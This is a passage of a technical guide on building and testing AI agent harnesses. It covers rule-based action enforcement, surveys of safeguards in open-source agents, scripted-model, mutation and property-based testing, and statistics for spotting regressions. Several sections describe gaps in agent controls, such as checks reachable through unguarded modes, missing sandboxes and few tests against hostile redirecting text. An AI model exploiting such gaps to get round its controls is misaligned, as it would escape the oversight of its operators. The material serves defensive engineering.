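If a configuration file reloaded during a run is malformed, toolregistry-hub logs the problem and continues with its current tools. This prevents a small mistake from interrupting every agent. But if an administrator makes a typing error while editing a permission policy to withdraw a dangerous tool, keeping the old policy leaves that tool available. Pausing is probably better for agents that can spend money or delete data.

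A developer can test this by starting the harness with no policy file, with an incomplete one, and with one that contains an unknown rule, and checking each time that no stand-in tool runs.

### Rules that run before each action

Some restrictions need more than a list of tools and arguments. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. For the bug-fixing agent, a rule could be:

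```
rule @inspect_other_commands
trigger Bash
check !is_test_command
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before a `Bash` call runs, the system evaluates `is_test_command`, a function the developer supplies. If the command isn't a test command, the user decides whether it may run. A rule can also stop the agent, take a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

The researchers tested hand-written rules on 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The researchers claim that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but the published counts support this only if one leaves out two categories in which inspection showed that the agent's code lacked the requested fault. The rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs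 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

In a second test, an agent controlled a simulated robot. Without rules, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, at rates of up to 79%. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a modest loss in exchange for preventing fires and electric shocks. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average in both tests, compared with 25 seconds for a typical programming run.

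These results show that people can write useful restrictions in this form, but they are less informative about unforeseen dangers, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model had more gaps, catching 87% of the risky programs in new cases and sometimes protecting only the sensitive files named in the examples. For the robot, the paper gives both 95.56% and 70.96% as the share of risky cases the generated rules caught. The first figure is probably precision, as stated in the abstract, meaning the share of alarms that were justified. If so, the rules missed 29% of the risky cases. One rule also banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

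AgentSpec lets an action proceed unless a rule intervenes, so a renamed or newly added tool may not trigger any rule. *ActGov* (2026) avoids this by first limiting the agent to the tools its task requires, then applying further rules within that limit. It also uses a model to classify some details, such as where an argument came from, which allows more precise rules. But updating that model could change the agent's permissions, so the version manifest should include that model too.

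Other systems use rules that depend on earlier events. *AgentCap* can allow a payment that the user requested and reject one whose recipient came from a document the agent read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends this to information that passes between several agents. A developer needs a sequence of calls to test such a rule, because the same payment may be allowed or forbidden depending on what happened before it.

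Enforcement can raise an agent's success instead of reducing it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case in which small checks on arguments and database contents did this by blocking forbidden database changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

### Safeguards in 157 open-source agents

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined how often real projects have such controls. They searched GitHub for agents with at least 100 stars as of May 2026 and kept 157 that could take actions such as running commands or editing files. For each agent, they used automated searches, summaries written with a language model and manual checks to record the ways it could act, its safeguards, its tests, and the situations that could lead to harm.

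| What the agent can reach | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandbox or isolation | Permission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 148 | 93% | 70% | 66% |
| Files | 153 | Not given | 70% | 66% |
| Network and outside services | 156 | 92% | Not given | 65% |
| Plugins and MCP tools | 144 | 94% | Not given | 68% |
| Browser sessions | 119 | 92% | Not given | 72% |

The shares for approval probably overstate the protection. The category includes login checks on a program's interface, which don't restrict what the model does afterwards. The percentages are also nearly the same in every row, which suggests that the researchers counted whether a project had a safeguard anywhere, not whether it covered that route. They stress that they checked whether safeguards were present but did not test whether these worked.

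The missing controls are therefore more informative. About 30% of the projects that can run commands have no visible sandbox, as do about 30% of those that can access files. About 35% of those with network access have no visible permission rules. In one project with no visible sandbox, an interface that required no login gave access to shell commands on the host machine.

The most relevant problem for upgrades is a check that applies in one mode but may not in another. In 123 projects, or 78%, the researchers found an action that the harness checks in interactive use but that can also be reached another way, such as through an automatic mode, a setup script or a programming interface. These places need review but are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Of the 123 projects, 84 have some form of sandbox and 82 have permission rules, but the counts don't show how many apply them in both modes.

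Tests for the dangers specific to agents are much less common than safeguards against them. Conventional tests appear in 137 projects (87%) and security or safety tests in 95 (61%), but only eight (5%) have tests that use hostile text to try to redirect the agent. Of the 45 projects where the researchers found that outside text could influence a later action, 44 (97.8%) lack such tests.

The sample consists of popular open-source projects, many of them coding agents, and private products may have controls that don't appear in a public repository. The researchers also did not measure how often two reviewers would assign the same labels, but labelling problems alone are unlikely to explain the low number of adversarial tests.

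Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action it protects instead of to one interface, and writing tests that fail if somebody removes the control. A developer can verify the bug-fixing agent's tests by deleting the permission check from a copy of the harness. All five negative tests should then fail, and any that still passes isn't testing the check.

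## How is harness code tested without calling a model?

A developer can test most of a harness without calling a language model, which makes the tests cheap enough to run after every change. How much the tests reveal depends on the replies the developer gives the harness in place of the model's, and on what the tests check afterwards.

### A model that follows a script

A scripted model needs only a few lines of code:

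```python
class ScriptedModel:
    def __init__(self, replies):
        self.replies = iter(replies)
        self.contexts = []

    def __call__(self, context):
        self.contexts.append(context)
        return next(self.replies)
```

The harness calls the fake model exactly as it would call a real one. Because `contexts` records everything the harness sent, a test can also check that the second call included the output of `npm test`.

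Replacing the `model` function is the easiest approach, but it bypasses the code that translates between the harness and the provider, where Zhang, Zhang and Tan found the most framework bugs. A fake server that sends replies in the provider's own format tests that code too. Joshi recommends using a fake server for each format and running every failure scenario on all of them. Joshi's own tests don't meet this standard. They include 150 scenarios but only 187 combinations of scenario and format, of which 114 use one of the four formats and only four use another.

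The prepared replies must match what a real provider could send, or the test may exercise a situation that never occurs. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of test stand-ins written by language models, therefore separately measures whether the stand-ins run, whether they behave like the ones developers wrote, and whether the tests can still detect incorrect interactions.

### Generating the replies at random

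A developer who writes every script by hand tests only the cases that come to mind. A property-based test generates inputs at random and checks conditions that must hold for all of them, which makes it a natural way to test invariants. Here is one for the budget, turn limit and allowlist, in simplified code for Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
EVENTS = ["valid", "bad_args", "unknown_tool", "timeout"]

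@given(script=lists(sampled_from(EVENTS), max_size=30),
       never_finishes=booleans(),
       budget=integers(0, 300), max_turns=integers(1, 20))
def test_invariants(script, never_finishes, budget, max_turns):
    world = FakeWorld(script, never_finishes, cost_per_call=12)

    def check():
        assert world.billed <= budget
        assert world.model_calls <= max_turns
        assert world.tools_run <= ALLOWED      # a subset of the allowlist

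    world.after_each_step = check
    stop_reason = run(world, ALLOWED, budget, max_turns)
    assert stop_reason in STOP_REASONS
```

`FakeWorld` contains the scripted model, a clock that jumps ahead instead of waiting, and a harmless stand-in for every tool name, including forbidden ones. It also keeps its own record of costs and the tools that were run.

| Generated input | What happens | What the harness should do |
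|---|---|---|
| `valid` | The model requests an allowed tool with correct arguments | Run the tool |
| `bad_args` | The arguments are malformed | Report the error to the model and run nothing |
| `unknown_tool` | The model requests a tool that isn't on the allowlist | Refuse the call |
| `timeout` | An allowed tool hangs past its time limit | Stop the tool and report the timeout |
| `never_finishes` | After the script ends, the model keeps requesting a tool | Stop at a limit |

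The simple loop introduced at the start would fail this test because it can exceed its budget by up to the cost of one reply. It would also fail because malformed arguments would cause an uncaught exception.

`check` runs after every model call and every tool call, so it fails as soon as the harness makes one call too many. A check at the end of the run would never execute if the harness got stuck in an endless loop.

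The test chooses `never_finishes` separately from the four events so that more runs reach the higher turn limits. If finishing were a fifth event, as likely as each of the others, only about 1% of runs (0.8²⁰) would reach a 21st turn, even without a limit.

### Shrinking a failure to two events

Suppose a developer wants to spare users a second approval when the model repeats a call that timed out, and changes the permission check:

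```python
            if call.name in allowed_tools or after_timeout:
                result = tools[call.name](call.args)
            else:
                result = "Refused: tool not allowed"
            after_timeout = (result == TIMED_OUT)
```

The new condition allows any call after a timeout, not just a repeated one. Separate tests for timeouts and unknown tools would both pass, because the fault appears only when a call to an unknown tool directly follows a timeout. A random script of ten events contains that pair about 46% of the time, so a test that runs a hundred such scripts is very unlikely to miss the fault.

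The first failing script may be long, and most of its events may have nothing to do with the fault. The library therefore shrinks it, trying smaller versions and keeping those that still fail:

| Script tried | Test result | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| valid, bad_args, valid, timeout, unknown_tool, valid, timeout, valid | Fails | Remove the last four events |
| valid, bad_args, valid, timeout | Passes | Restore them and remove only the last three |
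| valid, bad_args, valid, timeout, unknown_tool | Fails | Remove the first three |
| timeout, unknown_tool | Fails | Remove the timeout |
| unknown_tool | Passes | Restore it and remove the unknown tool |
| timeout | Passes | Keep both events |

The library also reduces the numbers to a budget of 24 cents and a limit of two turns, just enough for two calls. The developer can debug this two-event example and keep it as a permanent test.

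Shrinking works only if the same script always gives the same result. Joshi warns that a harness can accidentally vary its results by storing parallel results in the order they finish, using a different date from the test around midnight, or sending its first request before a tool server is ready. Joshi recommends running each scenario three to five times, including across midnight.

Even thousands of passing scripts cover only the kinds of event the developer described. This test never sends two tool calls in one reply or cuts a reply off halfway, so it can't find faults in how the harness handles either case.

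### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures in the parts around the harness. It is necessary because a scripted model that returns only complete replies never triggers the code that handles dropped connections, rate limits or retries. With a fake clock, a test can run through minutes of retries in milliseconds.

Joshi also placed a relay between the harness and a real provider. The relay could delay a reply, cut it off or send an error instead. When the relay cut the connection partway through a reply, the harness retried and finished within about five seconds. The harness gave up after about 260 seconds of real time when the relay returned an overload error for every request.

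The relay tests covered nine scenarios, each run three times. The model answered at least one request in 21 of the 27 runs, and all 21 ended as designed. But nine of those runs showed the user something wrong, such as a countdown that went up or an overload message when the problem was a rate limit. A test that checked only how the run ended would have passed all nine.

Joshi's unit tests have also passed while the installed program was faulty. In one case, the fake clock hid a real wait. A few tests that run the real program with a real clock are therefore worthwhile, even though they are slow.

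### Recording a real model and replaying it

A developer can record a real model's replies and play them back in later tests instead of writing replies by hand. Conffab's *Testing GenAI Applications*, a summary of a talk by Adrian Cole, recommends recording the network traffic with sensitive data removed. The tests then need no account and can't fail because of a rate limit, but they still use replies from a real service.

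A recorded reply is the model's response to one particular context. Suppose a developer records the four-turn run that fixed `auth.ts`, then adds the line that cuts tool results to 2,000 characters. The harness now leaves the three errors out of the context it sends on the second turn. A replay program that returns the replies in order still supplies the old edit, which fixes the bug. But the model wrote that edit after reading the errors, so the replay doesn't show what the model would do without them.

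Changing a prompt or tool definition affects even more of the recording, because the harness sends both on every turn. Every recorded reply is then a response to instructions the model would no longer receive.

A stricter replay program compares each new request with the recorded one and stops at a mismatch. It would catch the shortened test output, but it would also stop if only the date in the prompt had changed. The developer can set it to ignore known harmless differences such as dates. Making a new recording to accommodate other changes requires real model calls, and the recording still captures only one of many possible runs.

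An old recording contains replies from a real model, so it can still be used to test the code that reads replies and runs tools, as long as the provider's format hasn't changed.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* calls for stand-ins that also imitate how a tool's description affects an agent's reasoning. These stand-ins would have to predict the model's behaviour, and developers would need to check the predictions against the real model.

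A developer can also record the harness's output instead of the model's. Joshi recommends running every scenario with scripted replies before reorganising the code, and saving all requests, log lines and exit codes. If the reorganised harness produces anything different, the developer has changed its behaviour. Changing the prompt doesn't make this recording stale in the way it does a recording of model replies, because the scripted replies aren't meant to show what a model would say. The developer still has to approve the new request text.

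Joshi tests whether the recordings are sensitive enough by planting one-line mistakes in a copy of the harness, such as a retry limit that is off by one. If a mistake changes none of the recordings, the tests lack a scenario that would expose it.

### Line coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing

Mutation testing automates this idea. A program makes many copies of the harness, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original harness fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

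Coverage is simpler to measure. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes they exercise at points where the code can go more than one way. The turn limit in the loop shows how the three measures differ:

```python
        elif turns >= max_turns:   stop_reason = "max_turns"
```

A mutation program might change `>=` ("at least") to `>` ("greater than"), which allows one turn too many. Three tests with a scripted model give different results:

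| Test | Is the line covered? | Outcomes covered | Result on the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finishes on turn 2 of a possible 10 | Yes | Limit not reached | Passes |
| The model never finishes, the limit is 3, and the test expects `"max_turns"` | Yes | Both | Passes, after four turns |
| The same run, but the test also expects exactly three model calls | Yes | Both | Fails, because there are four |

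The first test counts as covering the line even though the harness never sets the stop reason. The second covers both outcomes, but it checks only the stop reason, which is the same in the mutant. The third, a boundary test, checks the behaviour exactly at the limit and is the only one that kills the mutant.

A perfect mutation score may be impossible, because some mutants behave just like the original and no test can detect them. If the program changed `>=` to `==`, the loop would still stop on the same turn, since `turns` goes up by one at a time and `max_turns` is at least one.

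### How well do ten agents test their harnesses?

In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues published all three measures for ten open-source agents in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. They chose projects with at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a release in the previous 18 months and tests they could run.

Their main interest was model-dependent code. To find it, their program starts at every statement that calls a model and follows the output through assignments, function arguments and return values. It also includes code that runs only if a value from the model meets some condition, and it repeats the search until it finds nothing new. Formally, if *S* is the set of statements that call a model and *H* is the set of harness statements, the model-dependent code is

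{ *h* ∈ *H* : *h* depends, directly or through other statements, on some *s* ∈ *S* }.

In the simple loop, even `build_context` depends on the model, because the trace contains earlier replies. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches, so it makes more decisions per line than the rest of the code.

| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
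|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Programming | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | Programming | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | General | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | Fixing reported issues | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
| Aider | Programming | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | Browser automation | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing reported issues | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
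| PR-Agent | Code review | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

All three columns are for model-dependent code. On average, the tests covered 44.27% of its lines and 41.18% of its branches, and killed 33.60% of the mutants. Each project counts equally in these averages, and Kimi Code alone raises mean line coverage from 39% to 44%. The differences between projects matter more than the averages to someone choosing an agent. Kimi Code's tests killed about 20 times the share of mutants that RD-Agent's did.

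No test ran the changed code in 38.36% of the mutants. In another 25.92%, the tests ran it but didn't detect the change. When the tests did run the changed code, they detected the change only a little over half the time.

The evidence that developers neglect model-dependent code in particular is weaker. In eight of the ten agents, this code had lower line coverage than the project as a whole. But its average branch coverage was higher, at 41% compared with 37%, and in the four projects where it was lower, the difference was at most two percentage points. The study gives no mutation scores for the rest of the code, so these can't be compared. Most of these harnesses have too few effective tests throughout their code.

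Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's results to the reusable testing tools its developers built, including fake models, scripted sequences of replies, and local servers that imitate a provider. With these, a developer can set up a realistic situation in a few lines and then vary it. OpenClaw also uses many stand-ins, but they are less organised, so developers often have to set up each situation again. Comparing two projects doesn't establish the cause, and OpenClaw, their counterexample, still has the third-highest scores for lines and mutants.

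### Which decisions do tests miss?

The researchers also randomly sampled 700 decisions in the model-dependent code, such as `if` conditions. Tests exercised every outcome for 26% of them, only some outcomes for 25%, and none for the remaining half.

| Type of decision | Decisions in sample | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checks | 30 | 50% |
| Handling requested tool calls | 165 | 38% |
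| Comparisons with a size or threshold | 107 | 19% |
| Handling tool results and other feedback | 87 | 18% |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 18% |
| Controlling the agent's workflow | 98 | 14% |

The types overlap because the researchers classified each decision in several ways. The differences among the bottom four rows could easily be due to chance, but the gap between tool calls and workflow control is too large to be explained that way.

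Tool calls are probably easier to test because each tool specifies its arguments, so a developer can write valid and invalid examples. A policy check is often a single function that a test can replace. Workflow control and error recovery usually depend on what happened over several earlier turns, so a test has to recreate that history first. Xiong and colleagues suggest these explanations but didn't test them.

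The low figure for thresholds is worrying because turn limits and budgets are threshold comparisons. A few boundary tests for each limit would improve coverage with little effort. Random sequences can help with the other neglected decisions, since they build up a history without the developer planning it.

### HarnessTester

To fill these gaps, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write the tests. The finished tests run without one. It works in a cycle:

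1. It runs the existing tests and finds model-dependent code that they don't cover.
2. It asks the language model for a test that reaches this code.
3. The model can look up the definitions it needs, for example which fields a tool call must contain.
4. HarnessTester runs the new test, has the model revise it if necessary, and moves on to the next gap.

Its main addition to earlier test generators is support for what the researchers call agent-harness contracts, the conditions that parts of a harness rely on when they exchange data. For example, a tool result must match the call that produced it. The prompt contains general rules for meeting these contracts, and the lookup in step 3 finds each project's details.

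HarnessTester and four existing test generators each had two hours per project, and all used GPT-5-mini. On average, HarnessTester raised coverage of model-dependent code by 25.84 percentage points for lines and 25.41 for branches. These gains were 76% and 85% larger than those of the best competitor on each project.

When the researchers removed the contract support, both gains fell to about 13 points, slightly less than the best competitors achieved. On OpenHands, removing only the rules in the prompt reduced the gain in line coverage by 43%, and removing only the lookup reduced it by 37%.

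In two hours, HarnessTester improved mutation scores much more on small projects. It raised SWE-agent's score by 43 points but OpenClaw's by only 0.39, killing just 185 more of OpenClaw's 46,967 mutants.

### Finding real bugs

Mutants are artificial, so Xiong and colleagues also collected 250 real bugs that the ten projects' existing tests had missed and their developers had fixed. They told each test generator which function or class the fix had changed, but not what the bug was. A test counted as a detection if it failed on the old code, passed on the fixed code and, according to a manual review, exposed the same bug.

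| Test generator | Bugs detected | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
| Best existing generator for each language | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

HarnessTester did far better than the existing generators but still missed 83% of the bugs, even with information about where to look. The comparison is somewhat uneven because HarnessTester cost more than three times as much in total, though less per bug ($1.80 versus $10.84), and because general generators tend to keep tests that pass on the current code. Such tests help prevent future regressions but can't reveal a bug that is already there.

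The researchers then ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the agents, choosing 100 functions from each of 11 codebases (OpenHands had split into several parts, and they used two). It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. The researchers could not report 11 of those 88 because they were in Roo Code, whose repository was closed to new reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77.

One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, which replaces passwords and other secrets before it saves an agent's history. The code replaced secrets in a list but not in a nested list, so those secrets remained readable in the saved file. To expose the bug, the test had to build a valid history with a secret in a nested list and then read the saved file. The best existing Python test generator missed this bug, as did HarnessTester without contract support.

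### False alarms and the limits of coverage

Seven (14%) of HarnessTester's 50 apparent detections among the historical bugs were false alarms. In one, the test left out a required field from a tool call and would pass only if the harness used a default that nobody had promised.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in everyday use. The experiment excluded every test that failed on both the old and the fixed code, but a developer looking for unknown bugs has no fixed version to compare with. Xiong and colleagues inspected every failure in the recent versions by hand but report only the real bugs, so the share of false alarms there is unknown.

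Results from a different test generator suggest it could be substantial. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) says that a coding agent called Agentic-PBT reported 984 likely bugs in Python code. The agent's developers reviewed 50 of the more promising reports and judged 28 to be real and the other 44% to be false alarms. The two rates come from different code and selection methods, so they don't show which generator is more reliable.

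Low coverage is good evidence of a problem, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the code works, as the turn-limit example shows. HarnessTester without contract support increased coverage about as much as the best existing generators did, but it detected 15 historical bugs compared with their two, so coverage alone was a poor guide to which generator would find more bugs.

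Coverage and mutation testing also examine only code that exists, so they can miss omissions. If a developer forgot to count compaction against the budget, there is no line to cover or change. The property-based test can catch this omission if its scripts are long enough to trigger compaction and the fake provider records every call.

### How developers test agents in practice

Earlier surveys counted tests by type and did not measure how much code the tests run. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications. They manually classified 377 test functions sampled from the frameworks and 382 from the applications.

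| What the test does or examines | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stand-in for some part of the system | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| Repeats one test with several chosen inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Compares output with a saved copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Uses the DeepEval library, which has a language model judge the output | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Examines tools, parsers and similar resources | 29.7% | About 39% |
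| Examines the model component | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Examines prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

Repeating a test with chosen inputs is about three times as common as in traditional software. Of the study's ten testing patterns, it is the closest to property-based testing, which isn't on the list and so is probably rare.

Hasan and colleagues consider the lack of prompt tests a serious blind spot. Only around four test functions in each sample, or about 1%, test prompts, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the true share would be below 3%. The low share for the model component is easier to defend, since an application's developers didn't write the model and can't repair it.

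*Tangent* (2026), by Pan, Stennett and colleagues, is another survey of testing in agent applications. According to Xiong and colleagues, it also found that developers use stand-ins for models extensively. They add that such surveys mainly describe patterns, such as whether a test covers one unit or the whole system, and don't measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the harness. Stand-ins appear in all ten projects in their own study, including those with the lowest coverage, so using them isn't enough to ensure high coverage.

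Dai and colleagues found that few of the 157 projects they studied tested failures involving several tool calls in a row. Xiong and colleagues found low coverage of workflow control, which points to the same weakness. Because the two studies used different methods, the gap is less likely to come from how either one classified its tests.

### What scripted replies can't show

*Behavioral Testing for Agents* (Donheiser, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that starts running a web search whenever a user says hello. Every unit test passes because the search tool works and the harness calls it correctly. The fault is in the model's decision to search, and tests that replace the model with scripted responses can't detect it.

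The same is true of any change to the prompt. A test can check that the harness includes a new instruction, puts it in the right place and sends it on every turn, but not whether a real model will follow it or become worse at something else. Anthropic's limit of 25 words between tool calls would have passed any test with scripted replies.

Joshi encountered this problem with a small model that sometimes wrote its closing message twice in different words. Joshi tried an instruction not to repeat the message, both alone and combined with a reworded result from the finishing tool. Neither option reduced repetition in ten real runs of each. Ten runs could have missed a modest improvement, but the model still repeated itself. Joshi solved the problem with a harness rule that displays only one closing message. That rule can be tested with a scripted model that repeats itself.

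## How can a behavioural regression be told from noise?

To find a behavioural regression, a developer has to run the harness with a live model, and the results vary even when nothing has changed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which pass over the benchmark was used. If a new release scores three points lower than the old one, the harness may be worse, or the difference may be noise.

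### No significant drop, or no large drop?

Suppose the old version solves 80 of 100 tasks and the new version solves 77 of another 100. A 95% confidence interval is a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For the change in success rate, it is

−0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 100) = −0.03 ± 0.114,

or anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 8. The interval includes zero, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 14 points. A team that only looks for a significant drop can get a clean result for almost any release by running too few tests.

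To show that a release is safe, the team has to choose the largest drop it would accept, called the margin, and show that the interval excludes any larger drop. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from −2 to +1 passes and one from −5 to +4 fails, although both include zero.

The team should choose the margin before it sees the results, or it may pick one that the release happens to meet. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that save money by checking their work less often, set a margin of 2 points before the main experiment, and its cheaper agent met that margin. On one dataset, the experiment was too small to support a stricter margin of 1 point.

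*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) illustrates the difference between ruling out a meaningful drop and failing to find a significant one. It compared answers with and without a harness on questions outside the harness's subject, using a scale from 0 to 5 and a margin of 0.25. For one model, the interval for the change ran from 0.00 to +0.13, well inside the margin. In a test with five models, the interval for the riskiest questions ran from −0.63 to +0.05, so the drop was not significant but could still be more than twice the margin.

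A team can also report the smallest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about themselves. The team could then state in a release note that any drop is probably below 2.7 points, and users could decide whether that is good enough.

### How many runs does a small drop take?

To detect a fall in success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each version needs about

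*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent runs. The value of *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting the drop if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 77%,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940.

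The comparison therefore takes about 5,880 runs in total. The table prices each run at 45 cents, because *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a median cost of about $225 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | $70 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | $260 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | $980 |
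| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | $2,650 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | $23,000 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to calculate how many runs they need before starting. Small tests can miss real drops, and they tend to exaggerate the size of the significant ones they find, because only an unusually large measured drop can reach significance in a small test.

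Showing that a release is safe takes about as many runs as showing that it is worse. If both versions really solve 80% of tasks, showing that any drop is below 3 percentage points takes about 2,790 runs of each version (with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 2.5% level). If the new version is really one point worse, it takes about 6,400 runs of each, because the true drop is closer to the 3-point margin.

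### What pairing saves

The formula assumes that each version gets its own random sample of tasks, so one version may get harder tasks than the other. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this source of variation. McNemar's test then uses only the tasks that exactly one version solved. It compares the number that only the old version solved (regressions) with the number that only the new version solved (gains). If the versions are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to be a gain as a regression.

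Suppose that 8% of tasks are regressions and 5% are gains, which again gives a net drop of 3 points. The number of pairs needed is about

7.85 × (0.13 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,130,

so pairing cuts the runs per version by about 60%.

The saving depends on how often the versions disagree. The 13% in this example is close to the 12.3% that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found when they ran the same release twice. Other agents vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes nine full passes over SWE-bench Verified per agent, and 15 with 95% power. By the same method, a 3-point difference takes four passes, or 2,000 runs per agent.

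Counting gains and regressions separately also reveals regressions that an average score hides. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. These can occur even when the total score improves. Harness updates can have the same effect, so a task that a user relies on every day can stop working while the average rises.

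A single pair of runs can't show which flips between pass and fail are real. *The Regression Tax* (2026) tested libraries of instructions for agents on 486 tasks, with one run per task under each condition. If two identical runs disagree on 12.3% of tasks, a test of that size would produce about 60 flips even if nothing had changed. McNemar's test accounts for this in the overall comparison, but a developer should rerun a task several times before spending a day investigating its apparent regression.

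Poor record-keeping can make pairing impossible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 outcomes for each condition but couldn't use a paired test because it hadn't linked results for the same problem across conditions. When tasks are run repeatedly, *AgentRewind* (2026) combines all runs of a task into one success rate before comparing versions, because treating each run as a separate task would produce significant differences too easily.

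Repeating the same tasks can't remove every kind of uncertainty. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 separate lines of harness revisions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, and could reliably detect an average change as small as about 6.5 points. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. Under one assumption about the noise, even unlimited repeats would have lowered the detectable change only to 5.9 points, because the revisions' effects varied so much. A harness developer faces the equivalent problem when a change helps some tasks and hurts others, and adding new tasks is then more useful than rerunning the old ones.

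### Large changes in cost show up sooner

A test of success rates uses only a pass or fail from each run, but each run also produces token, turn and tool-call counts, which can change a lot in one update. One Qwen Code release used 52% more tokens than the previous release, with the same success rate.

Token counts are skewed by a few very long runs, so it is better to compare their logarithms. If these have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a 50% increase takes about

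*n* = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / (ln 1.5)²

runs per version. With σ at 0.8, that is about 60 runs. If both versions attempt the same tasks and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5, about a dozen tasks are enough. Both spreads are invented but plausible, and a team can measure its own from old traces.

Token counts have this advantage only because the changes are often large. Detecting a 3% increase with the same spread would take about 11,500 unpaired runs. An increase in tokens also isn't necessarily a regression, since the agent may be solving harder tasks.

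### False alarms at 12 releases a week

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted about 12 Codex releases a week. If each metric has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm at each release, a team releasing at that pace gets 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 false alarms a week per metric, or about 31 a year. With five metrics, it could get three a week, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

The most useful remedy for false alarms is to repeat the test with new runs whenever it fails. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will fail by chance for only 0.25% of harmless releases, or about one every 33 weeks at 12 releases a week. Requiring both tests to fail also makes it easier to miss a real drop. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the drop, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second test should use more runs.

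A team can also adjust for the number of metrics. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five metrics, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm for a release at 5% or less. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a dashboard with dozens of metrics. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of agents' long-term memory, uses each correction for a different group of comparisons. It also sets a rule in advance that safety must improve and accuracy must fall by no more than 3 points. Naming one or two deciding metrics beforehand leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

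Another option is to test one release candidate a week instead of all 12 releases. The team should compare it with the previous candidate and with a fixed older version. Without the fixed version, ten updates that each lower the score by half a point could all pass, and the agent would end up five points worse.

### How AgentAssay works

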